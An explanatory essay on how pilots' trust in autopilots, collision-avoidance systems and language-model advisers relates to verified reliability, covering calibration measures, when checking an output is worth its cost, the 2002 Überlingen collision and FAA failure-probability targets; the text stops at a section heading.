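# Human trust in automated systems that control safety-critical functions

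## Background: what automation does in aircraft and what makes a function safety-critical

For decades, automation has controlled an airliner's altitude, speed and direction for most of the time between take-off and landing, with two pilots watching. Companies are now bringing language models, a newer kind of software, to the flight deck. A language model is trained to produce text, but it can also operate equipment by issuing commands through other software.

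An autopilot and a language model can run side by side in a cockpit. Suppose an aircraft is cruising, and a label on the instrument panel shows that the autopilot is holding 35,000 feet. On a tablet nearby, a language model has answered the crew's question about a fuel warning by telling them to switch on the left centre-tank pump. Neither output is marked as uncertain, but the reasons for believing them are quite different. Before the autopilot entered service, its manufacturer specified how closely it had to hold an altitude, and engineers tested it against that figure. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above one another, US operating rules require newer designs to stay within 65 feet of the chosen altitude in smooth, level flight. There is no comparable figure for the pump advice. The model's developer may know what share of some set of test questions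 it answers correctly, but nobody specified beforehand what it must answer to this question, on this aircraft, with this warning showing. A wrong answer could do harm, since a bad pump selection can starve an engine of fuel or leave a pump running dry in an empty tank.

### Safety-critical functions

A function is safety-critical if its failure can directly cause death or serious injury. Controlling an aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose above or below the horizon) is clearly safety-critical, but running the seat-back screens is not.

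The term "safety-critical" describes a function, and one piece of equipment may perform several. How dangerous a failure is also depends on when it happens. If the autopilot stops holding altitude in cruise, an alert crew can take over by hand with thousands of feet to spare. The same failure fifty feet above a runway in fog may leave the crew no time to respond.

The word "directly" in the definition needs care when a system only gives advice. Bad advice about a fuel pump harms nobody until someone acts on it, so the advice is one step removed from the safety-critical function of supplying fuel to the engines. That step protects people only if the pilot checks the advice before touching the switch. If the pilot has stopped checking, the advisory system in effect controls the fuel supply.

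### What the automation does and what the pilots do

An autopilot moves the surfaces that turn and pitch the aircraft. To hold an altitude it runs a feedback loop: an instrument derives the aircraft's altitude from air pressure, a computer subtracts that from the altitude the crew selected, and the difference determines how far the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, should move. In its simplest form the rule is

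commanded climb rate = K × (selected altitude − measured altitude)

where K is a constant that the engineers choose. If K is 5 per minute, an aircraft 40 feet too low gets a command to climb at 200 feet per minute, and at 20 feet too low the command has fallen to 100. An aircraft that followed these commands exactly would halve its error about every eight seconds. Real autopilots add terms to damp the motion and limits on how sharply the aircraft may pitch, but anyone who has the rule can work out in advance what the autopilot will command.

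The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust. In level cruise, it usually holds the selected speed while the autopilot holds altitude. In a climb, the autothrottle often sets a fixed thrust instead, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The crew therefore has to know which mode each system is in, as well as whether it is on.

An automatic landing system guides the aircraft down to the runway, usually by following one radio beam for left-right alignment and another for the angle of descent. Close to the ground, a radio altimeter measures the remaining height, the system raises the nose to soften the touchdown, and the autothrottle cuts the thrust. On many airliners, the system then steers the aircraft along the runway centreline. Airlines use automatic landing mainly in poor visibility. The crew chooses the destination and runway and sets the system up.

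Two pilots divide the remaining work by task. The pilot flying is responsible for the aircraft's path, whether they move the controls or set the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks that path, works the radio, reads checklists and speaks up when something departs from the plan. The captain and first officer commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next, but the captain remains in command. After a fuel warning, the pilot monitoring would typically turn to the manufacturer's checklist, and a language model that answers the same question gives the crew a second source to weigh against it.

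Once the autopilot is on, the pilot flying also monitors it. Part of the skill is noticing when to stop relying on it. The pilot Alex Fiorini told a business-aviation safety meeting in October 2026 that crews must know when cockpit automation has stopped helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits*.

### Advising, acting under supervision and acting alone

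A system on the flight deck can advise a person who then acts, act while a person watches and is expected to step in if needed (supervised automation), or act alone with no one expected to intervene. Its role depends at least as much on what people are expected to do as on the technology. For example, airliners have long carried a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and issues a spoken instruction to climb or descend when one comes too close. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the same manoeuvre in response to the same hazard while the pilots supervise.

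FOR-DEC AI is a new advisory product that Kairós Aeroespacial built to help crews organise operational information, compare options and identify uncertainty. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," says the company, which wants crews to be able to trace the software's reasoning. Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose it as one of ten finalists from 50 submissions to a competition held in September 2026, which places it at the demonstration stage. The conference audience voted on the medals, and that vote did not test how often the software's advice is right.

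Other advisory products are at a similar stage or slightly further along. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, found more than a dozen companies developing AI cockpit software, with some products already on sale, despite expecting to find nothing near ready for small aircraft. One of these products, Daedalean's PilotEye, uses cameras to detect collision hazards. Jeppesen ForeFlight, whose flight-planning app many pilots carry on a tablet, has begun work with the aircraft maker Archer Aviation to transcribe spoken air traffic instructions in real time. Daleo (2026), in *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile*, reports that the companies will share more next year, so the feature was still being integrated in November. A misheard altitude would look the same on the screen as a correct one. For airliners, Airbus signed an agreement in May 2026 with Mistral AI, a French developer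 of language models, to work on documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*.

The ordinary autopilot is the example of supervised automation already in service. Joby Aviation has gone further in flight demonstrations. In September 2026, a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility aircraft that the company had converted, crossed the United States in stages from California to North Carolina. According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026), it covered 3,199 miles, including taxiing, take-offs and landings, and rerouted around thunderstorms, while the safety pilot on board made no control inputs. Staff supervised it remotely from as far as 2,323 miles away, so the flight described as "fully autonomous" had people both on board and on the ground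 ready to intervene. The crossing is a considerable achievement and shows that the system can handle a varied route and a busy airport, but one crossing is far too short to reveal rare faults or show how often such a system fails. It is also unclear how much the remote supervisors contributed, because the claim of no control inputs covers only the safety pilot.

Merlin, a company in Boston, is seeking certification for a similarly ambitious system. Its Merlin Pilot landed a Cessna Grand Caravan at the Oshkosh air show in July 2026. The company told Walsh (*Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh*, 2026) that the system had already made hundreds of autonomous flights at test facilities. Regulators have reviewed parts of its software (Ryan, *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, 2026) but have not yet certified it. The goal is for the system to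 operate from take-off through touchdown.

Most of Merlin's military work is still planned or proposed. An $8.9 million order moves its programme for the C-130J, a four-engine transport, toward ground tests and flight demonstrations (Ryan, *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program*, 2026). The company also plans to demonstrate medical evacuation with uncrewed Caravans in Morocco (Ryan, *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations*, 2026). The SkyCourier UX, a cargo aircraft that would carry about 6,000 pounds with no crew on board, is only a proposal (Ryan, *Textron, Merlin Unveil Autonomous SkyCourier Concept*, 2026). Someone on the ground may be supervising an uncrewed aircraft, so an empty cockpit does not by itself mean that the system acts alone.

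Garmin Autoland acts alone in emergencies such as a pilot's collapse. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it starts itself when it detects that the pilot has stopped interacting with the aircraft. It then selects an airport, calculates a route that accounts for terrain and weather, communicates with air traffic control and lands. Regulators first certified it in May 2020. Walsh reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026) that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now carry it. It reached twin-engine jets for the first time in 2026.

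The number of aircraft equipped with Autoland does not measure how well it performs, however. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, notes a single recorded activation in a real emergency, which ended in a safe landing. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any underlying success rate, so the case for Autoland has to rest on the testing behind its certification and on what would happen without it. When no one on board can land the aircraft, even an imperfect system is a large improvement. This argument would not apply to a system that replaced a healthy pilot on every flight.

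### Language models and conventional flight software

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first have the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce its errors. They then train it further toward answers that people or automatic checks rate well. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

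The finished answer shows none of those probabilities. For example, after the words "switch on the", the model might assign 0.55 to "left" and 0.42 to "right". The program picks "left", and the crew reads the same instruction it would have read at 0.99. Even the 0.55 is only the probability that "left" comes next in the text, which may not match the probability that the left pump is the correct one.

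A model that produces only text cannot move a switch, so developers connect it to equipment by giving it a written list of commands, each with a name and the values it accepts, such as one that turns a named pump on or off. When the model's output contains a command in the agreed format, an ordinary program reads it, sends the signal to the equipment and returns the result to the model as text. The model can then produce another command. Very little changes inside the model when it goes from adviser to controller in this way. Its words about the left pump now go to a program instead of to a pilot who could refuse to act on them.

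Merlin's communication system is similar to this design but narrower. It uses machine learning to interpret spoken air traffic instructions and can convert those about heading, altitude and airspeed into commands for the flight-control computer. The short list of commands limits the effects of an error, but a wrong altitude can still cause a collision.

Unlike a language model, conventional flight software gets its behaviour from requirements that engineers write first. They then write code to meet those requirements and test it against each one. In the review that Merlin completed in August 2026, New Zealand's aviation authority examined whether the company had tested and verified the software against requirements set earlier in the process. For the machine learning in the communication system, Merlin and the authority had to agree separately on what evidence regulators would need. Ryan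 reports that they have reached that agreement, but Merlin still has to provide the evidence.

Software can meet all its requirements and still kill people if the requirements are wrong. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function worked much as designed when it responded to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A language model differs from conventional flight software because no document states the correct answer to each question a crew might ask, so testers can only sample the model's behaviour and estimate how it will do on the rest. Randomness is not the essential difference, since developers can set up a model to give the same answer every time to the same question.

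Even if a system tests well, someone must still decide whether to let it act. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) distinguishes a system's ability to make a decision from its permission to make it, and adds that a person may be formally responsible for an outcome without the time, information or technical means to control it. Regulators grant permission formally, and pilots grant something close to it whenever they accept an output without checking it. Pilots often do so out of trust, the attitude that a system will do what is needed when they could come to harm if it does not.

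When a person supervises an automated system, safety depends partly on how closely the person watches it, and people tend to watch less closely what they trust. It is therefore much less plausible that test evidence alone should settle what such a system controls than it would be for a system that acts alone. How should people's trust in a system affect what regulators and operators allow it to control?

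## Trust, reliance and calibration

A pilot's trust in a system, meaning what the pilot thinks of it, is distinct from reliance, which is how the pilot uses it. A captain may think poorly of an autothrottle and still leave it engaged for nine hours, during which it sets the thrust.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude towards people or machines when the outcome is uncertain and the person trusting is vulnerable. Nobody needs to trust a system if they can see that its output is right or if its failure would not harm them. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output, using the system, or leaving it to work without intervening.

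Other researchers define trust differently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, which Lee and See acknowledge as the most widely used, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and some writers go further and equate trust with the act of relying. Lee and See object that if trust is the behaviour, a researcher who sees a pilot leave the autopilot on must record trust, even if the pilot was only too busy to switch it off. They prefer a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a first officer has seen an autopilot level off correctly forty times (belief), feels comfortable with it (attitude), plans to let it handle the next climb (intention) and does so (behaviour). Workload, lack of time or the effort of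 setting the system up can prevent the pilot from acting on the intention. Pilots' confidence in their own flying also matters, because they are choosing between the autopilot and flying manually.

That comparison explains how a pilot can rely on a system without trusting it. Suppose an airliner has fuel for one approach and every airport within range is in fog. The captain has twice seen this aircraft's automatic landing system touch down too far along the runway, and gives it only a 97% chance of landing safely, which is very low by airline standards. The captain gives a manual landing a 60% chance. The captain should clearly let the system land, and would then be relying on it completely despite having little trust in it. An observer who inferred trust from the captain's use of the system would be wrong.

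A passenger in row 23 presents the opposite case. This passenger has never heard of an autothrottle and trusts the aeroplane completely. The attitude fits Lee and See's definition, but the beliefs under it concern airlines, crews and the general safety of flying, and none concern the automation. Lee and See write of "functional specificity", the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and modes, and the passenger's trust has almost none. It might happen to match the autopilot's reliability, but it would be just as high if mechanics had fitted a worse autopilot that morning. It also has no effect on the controls. The passenger relied on the whole arrangement once, by boarding. For safety, then, the trust that matters most belongs to people who can still change what happens: the crew, any remote supervisors, and the officials who approve the equipment. (A passenger who has to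 start Garmin Autoland joins that group abruptly, with no knowledge of the system and no alternative to it.)

In experiments, too, people's behaviour does not always follow their attitudes. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a qualitative synthesis published in 2026, compared studies of people who took advice from AI systems in risky or conflicting situations. When people reported less trust, their reliance did not consistently fall to match. The synthesis gives no figure for the gap, and it found that few studies had measured what people did after a system's performance declined. Some people may have had no better source of advice. Others may rely on a system whenever their trust is above some level, say 80%, so that a fall from 95% to 85% does not change their behaviour. Constant reliance is not irrational in that case. But an airline that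 surveys its crews after an incident and finds their trust shaken would have to observe their behaviour before concluding that they now check the system more often.

Another weakness of questionnaires is that people may not distinguish trust from related ideas. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of skin lesions, 15 cases each. For each case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. They had difficulty telling the three apart, even with a bonus for estimating quality accurately. Participants did not have to act on the predictions, so the experiment did not measure reliance, and pilots who know a system well might make finer distinctions. Still, the result suggests that a trust rating is often an estimate of accuracy.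 This would be a problem for theories that treat trust as a separate attitude, but it would make it easier to compare people's trust with a system's actual record.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for at least a day and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

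Misuse and disuse are behaviours. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but not always. For example, a pilot who is too busy to engage a helpful mode disuses it without distrusting it.

Misuse can persist even when a system performs poorly enough for people to notice. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect ...* cites experiments on automated diagnosis in which people depended less on an aid as its reliability fell, but still too much. Below about 75% reliability, they might keep using the aid even when they would have done better without it.

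Disuse often begins with false alarms, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often cause them by forgetting how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, a hypothetical smoke detector sounds on 99% of flights with a fire and 1% of flights without one. If a fire breaks out on one flight in 10,000, a million flights would include 100 with a fire, 99 of which set off the alarm, and 999,900 without a fire, 9,999 of which also set it off. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, although the detector is 99% accurate both with and without a fire.

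A crew that has learned to expect false fire alarms is right about the odds, but ignoring an alarm would still be reckless because a real fire could kill everyone on board. Even when a crew's trust matches a system's reliability, the decision to rely on it should also depend on the stakes.

Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for automation that designers build and managers introduce without due regard for its effects on human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which makes designers and managers partly to blame for them. If a crew silences a detector after ninety-nine false alarms, for example, the error started with whoever chose the alarm threshold.

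### Can anyone trust a machine?

On a common philosophical view, people can rely on machines but cannot trust them, because trust makes betrayal possible. A person can reasonably feel wronged when a colleague breaks a promise, but only disappointed when an alarm clock fails, because the clock owed them nothing. Lee and See collect definitions of trust, including two from Bernard Barber (1983) that make the same distinction. The first is the expectation that someone will perform a role competently, and the second is the expectation that they will honour a duty to put another person's interests above their own.

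The distinction between expecting competence and expecting care matters very little for measuring trust or predicting reliance. Pilots form expectations of an autopilot's competence, those expectations influence what they do, and calibration concerns only competence. The distinction does matter for responsibility, because the engineers who built the autopilot, the airline that bought it and the officials who approved it all have duties to the passengers, while the autopilot has none. An accident inquiry therefore cannot stop at the finding that the crew trusted the software. A language model makes the two expectations easier to confuse because its advice reads like a colleague's, and Lee and See note that people often respond to computers much as they respond to human collaborators. A pilot may come to expect care from a system that is, at most, competent.

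### Calibration and discrimination

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust, which they call "distrust". "Resolution" is their term for how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A pilot who trusts an autopilot equally in smooth air and in severe turbulence has poor resolution. Discrimination is the closely related ability to tell whether each individual output is correct.

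Measuring trust requires expressing an attitude as a number. Researchers usually ask people how likely they think an output is to be right. Wen and Mounir (2025), in *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety*, similarly simplify a driver's trust to a belief about probability, which the driver revises after successes and failures. This leaves out much of what people mean by trust, but researchers can check a belief of 90% against how often outputs are right, which they can't do with an answer like "fairly trusting".

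The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts a person's judgements into groups by how confident the person was. Within each group, the researcher compares the average confidence with the share of outputs that were in fact correct, and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (judgements in group ÷ all judgements) × |share correct − average confidence|

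An ECE of zero means that outputs given 70% confidence were right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. The score depends somewhat on how outputs are grouped by confidence.

For discrimination, the usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve in question shows what happens as a person accepts outputs at lower and lower confidence: it plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted. The area has a simpler meaning, however. Pair every correct output with every wrong one and count how often the person was more confident in the correct one, with a tie worth half:

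AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (correct outputs × wrong outputs)

Someone who guesses will score about 0.5. Someone who is always more confident in correct outputs than in wrong ones will score 1.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. User A knows only the overall record, so A gives every answer a 90% chance of being correct. User B can recognise 80 answers as certain and gives each of them a 100% chance, and all 80 are correct. B gives each of the other 20 a 50% chance, and 10 of them are correct.

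A and B both have an ECE of zero, because average confidence equals the share correct in A's single group (both are 90%) and in each of B's two groups. For the AUC, each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, so 90 correct and 10 wrong answers make 900 pairs, and each tie counts as half. A ties on all 900 pairs, so its AUC is 450 ÷ 900, or 0.5. B's 80 certain answers each outrank all 10 wrong ones, which gives 800 correctly ranked pairs. The 10 correct answers in B's doubtful group tie with the 10 wrong ones, and these 100 ties add 50. B's AUC is 850 ÷ 900, or about 0.94.

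Both users are perfectly calibrated, but only B knows which answers to check. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in ECE when it is used to judge software that estimates whether a language model's answer is right. An estimator that always gives the model's average success rate gets a perfect score but doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper also describes the reverse case, represented here by User C, who gives every correct answer a 75% chance of being right and every wrong answer a 25% chance.

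| User | Confidence given | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% to all 100 answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 100% to 80 answers, 50% to 20 | 0 | 0.94 |
| C | 75% to the 90 correct answers, 25% to the 10 wrong ones | 0.25 | 1 |

C has the worst calibration of the three and is the best at finding errors. An airline would benefit from having C in the cockpit, provided it told C to check everything below 50%.

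A's exact knowledge of the overall rate is useful to someone deciding whether to buy or certify a system, but a pilot looking at one answer on a tablet needs discrimination. The crew with the fuel warning can know the overall rate at best, because the model's answer does not include its internal probabilities.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check an output depends on three quantities: the probability p that the output is correct, the loss L that follows if it is wrong and nobody notices, and the cost c of checking. Assume for now that a check always catches an error. Accepting the output unchecked then costs nothing with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, an average of (1 − p) × L. Checking costs c every time. So a check is worthwhile when

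(1 − p) × L > c

or, rearranged, when p is below 1 − c/L. Subramani and colleagues derive a more general threshold for trusting a model's output from the rewards of accepting and rejecting right and wrong answers. It reduces to this one if accepting a correct answer saves c and rejecting a wrong one saves L − c.

When lives are at stake, an automated system must be extremely reliable before skipping a check is justified. If the loss from an undetected error, L, is a million times the burden of a check, c, then checking is worthwhile unless the probability that the system is right, p, exceeds 99.9999%. Even at 99.99%, the average loss from not checking is 0.0001 × 1,000,000c, or 100c.

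A million is a modest figure. If a check takes ten seconds of a pilot's time, a million checks take about 2,800 hours, or roughly three years of airline flying, and a fatal accident costs far more than three years of one pilot's work. However, L is the average loss from an uncaught error, and most errors do not end in a crash. If only one wrong pump selection in a thousand would bring an aircraft down, L is about a thousandth of the cost of a crash.

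Applying the rule to the two calibrated users shows the value of discrimination. If L is 20c, user A expects to lose 0.1 × 20c, or 2c, on each unchecked answer. This is more than c, so A checks all 100 answers, for a total of 100c. User B checks only the 20 doubtful answers, for a total of 20c, and catches the same ten errors. If L is only 5c, A expects to lose 0.5c per unchecked answer, so A checks none and loses 50c to the ten errors. B still checks the 20 doubtful answers, for a total of 20c, and loses nothing more.

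At a million to one, B's advantage almost disappears. B can skip checking the 80 certain answers only if the chance of an error among them is below one in a million, and 80 correct answers out of 80 are far too few to establish that. Good judgement about which outputs look doubtful can save a great deal of work in an office, but it is a poor reason to leave confident-looking outputs unchecked in a cockpit.

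Checks do not catch every error. A check that catches an error with probability d is worthwhile when d × (1 − p) × L exceeds c, where p is the system's reliability, L is the loss from an uncaught error and c is the cost of the check. If L is a million times c and the system is 99.99% reliable, even a check that catches only 2% of errors is worthwhile. But such a check leaves 98% of the danger in place. The rule shows only whether checking is better than not checking, not whether the system is safe enough to use.

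The rule also assumes that c is fixed, but sometimes the main drawback of a check is the time it takes. If stopping to check raises the probability of disaster by q, the expected loss from checking is roughly c + q × L, and checking is worthwhile only when 1 − p exceeds q + c/L. Suppose the delay adds five percentage points to the chance of a collision. Then checking makes sense only if the system is wrong more than 5% of the time, however terrible the collision would be. High stakes are a reason to check if there is time, and to decide in advance what to obey in situations where there won't be.

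### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft while a colleague rested. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus, using a second screen and radio frequency. Maintenance work had disabled his radar's visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

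The controller noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The crew began to descend as he finished speaking, and at that moment the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, announced "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing.

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down," referring to the controller. The controller repeated his order and then gave the wrong direction for the other aircraft, so the captain searched to the right while the Boeing approached from the left. The Boeing's crew had responded to TCAS within two seconds and were also descending. They reported this by radio, but the controller did not hear them. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS instructed the Tupolev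 to climb more steeply, and the copilot spoke up again. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard them died.

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter for the investigation and found that the first TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The Tupolev crew's behaviour was therefore disuse of a system that had given correct instructions. The collision killed 71 people and shows that trusting machines too little can also be dangerous.

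It is harder to establish whether this was also undertrust. The BFU suggests that the captain may have had reservations about TCAS, had high expectations of controllers, or not known the system well enough to realise that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite instruction. It could not determine which of these reasons applied, or whether several did. The BFU also assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. If so, the captain did not reject the system in general. He had already acted on the controller's instruction and gave it priority over the one from TCAS.

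The captain's training and manuals could have led him to trust TCAS less than it deserved, even if he reasoned well. The airline's flight manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. International rules left pilots free to use their own judgement. Neither of the two pilots at the controls had ever followed a real TCAS instruction, and their airline had no simulator in which to practise. The BFU lists the incomplete and contradictory regulations among the causes of the accident.

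Calibration is usually described as a match between people's trust in a system and the system's reliability, which assumes that the reliability does not depend on the trust. The collision also shows that this assumption can fail. TCAS coordinates its instructions between two aircraft, so the protection it gave one crew in 2002 depended partly on whether the other crew trusted it enough to obey. The Boeing's pilots followed its instructions and died. The version then in use could reverse an instruction in flight, but only under conditions that this encounter did not meet. Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have produced a reversal, and that the Boeing could have escaped by obeying it.

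Neither crew had time to check. The aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots, and the manufacturer's manual allowed pilots five seconds to respond. Asking the controller to explain, or looking for the other aircraft's lights, would have used up the time needed for the manoeuvre. The crews also could not have judged the other aircraft's height and path by eye at night. The BFU concluded that a pilot in this position has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

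It therefore recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. It also called for better training to raise pilots' confidence in the system. The rule is the more interesting remedy because it changes reliance directly. A captain who doubts TCAS can obey it as promptly as one who trusts it, and each crew has a reason to expect the other to obey too. Such a rule is justified only if the people who write it know how the system performs when everyone complies, which they could find out for TCAS by simulation.

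### Tasks with and without a right answer

After Überlingen, investigators could say what the Tupolev should have done. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many decisions have no such clear answer, and that researchers have applied calibration well beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which way to go. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool's answer was correct and the hiker's trust in it was well placed, but neither fact shows whether taking the path was a good decision, since the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

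Benk and Sokol argue that calibration depends on three assumptions. First, someone must be able to tell whether an output was correct, or there is no reliability for trust to match. Second, the standard of correctness must stay fixed, although people often work out what they want only while deciding, and an AI system's advice may change their minds. Third, the goals and options must be settled in advance, so that the only remaining choice is whether to accept the advice. Problems that meet these conditions are "small-world" problems, a term from decision theory. In "large-world" problems, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, and part of the work is deciding what the problem is. Benk and Sokol want researchers to study how people and AI systems identify and discuss uncertainty together, including uncertainty about goals and about how to decide. Trusting the system would then be one of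 several strategies, alongside others such as following a rule or proceeding in small steps.

Some researchers reply that calibration needs a more exact definition, based on decision theory. Benk and Sokol discuss two versions of this reply. Guo and colleagues (2024) define good reliance by comparison with an ideal decision-maker who knows what each outcome is worth and updates probabilities correctly. Hullman and colleagues (2025) find that experiments on AI advice often leave the decision problem underspecified. They argue that without a decision-theoretic framework, researchers can describe what participants did but cannot rigorously judge whether they did it well. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only because it assumes the decision problem is already settled, which excludes the situations that interest them most.

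Benk and Sokol are right that a precise formula does not create a correct answer where there was none. The checking rule has the same limit, because p has no meaning without a standard for calling an output wrong. But Hullman and colleagues' point is also a problem for Benk and Sokol's own proposal. If nobody can say what would have counted as a good decision, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a richer dialogue between person and machine had improved it. Benk and Sokol suggest judging the process, by asking whether the way of framing the decision reflected the person's goals, and they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. They also accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how many real decisions are well defined.

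A large share of the tasks in flying have a correct answer, because engineers and regulators have spent decades defining them. A crew holding 35,000 feet, for example, has a permitted error of 65 feet. Keeping a selected speed, following a radio beam to the runway and touching down within a marked zone are similar. A transcription of a controller's instruction can also be checked against a recording. Avoiding another aircraft almost meets this standard, but the result depends on two crews.

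The fuel-pump question is less straightforward. An engineer who knew the aircraft and the state of its tanks could usually say which pump to select, so the question has a correct answer even though no document lists it in advance. However, a developer's test questions may not resemble the ones crews will ask in difficult conditions.

Choosing where to land after a serious fault only partly involves questions with right answers, such as whether the fuel will reach a given airport and whether the runway is long enough. There is no right answer to how a captain should weigh a sick passenger's need for a hospital against a line of thunderstorms and an unfamiliar runway. Two good captains might choose differently, with no later evidence to show which choice was better. FOR-DEC AI, which compares options, is meant to support this kind of decision. A figure for how often its advice is "right" would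 mean little unless its makers first defined "right".

Designers can sometimes make an ill-defined decision well defined by setting the criteria themselves. Engineers can test whether Garmin Autoland correctly applies its rules for choosing an airport, and a perfect score would justify trusting it to follow them. The test would not show whether those rules were right for a particular passenger on a particular day.

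## Verified reliability and what testing can show

When a task has a right answer, engineers can count how often a system gets it right. Verified reliability is the rate of correct performance that tests, analysis or service records have shown under stated conditions. To measure it, engineers must first decide what counts as a failure and which conditions the system will meet in service.

A reliability figure applies to the conditions in which it was measured. An autopilot that always stays within 65 feet of its set altitude in smooth, level flight may do much worse in severe turbulence. Averages over mixed conditions can also mislead. Suppose an automatic landing system fails once in 100,000 landings in light wind and once in 100 in a strong crosswind, and one landing in 1,000 has a strong crosswind. Its overall failure rate is about one in 50,000. An airline can use that figure to add up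 its risk over a year, but a crew about to land in a strong crosswind faces a risk 500 times higher.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known reliability target appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advises makers of airliners on how to show that their systems are safe enough. The analysis starts from "failure conditions", the effects that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people in it. Losing all control of pitch would be one. The worse the effect, the less often it may happen.

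| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

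The FAA calls the last row "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the event to occur during the working life of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 60 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, a given catastrophic failure condition has about a 6% chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

The target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. All system-related catastrophes together should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours. It proved impractical to add up every hazard and compare the total with that limit, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic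 failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one per billion hours. The target thus applies to each failure condition separately, and it depends on very round estimates.

A manufacturer cannot satisfy the FAA just by calculating that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in a billion. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the calculation does not help if experience shows that the event can happen.

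### What a clean test record proves

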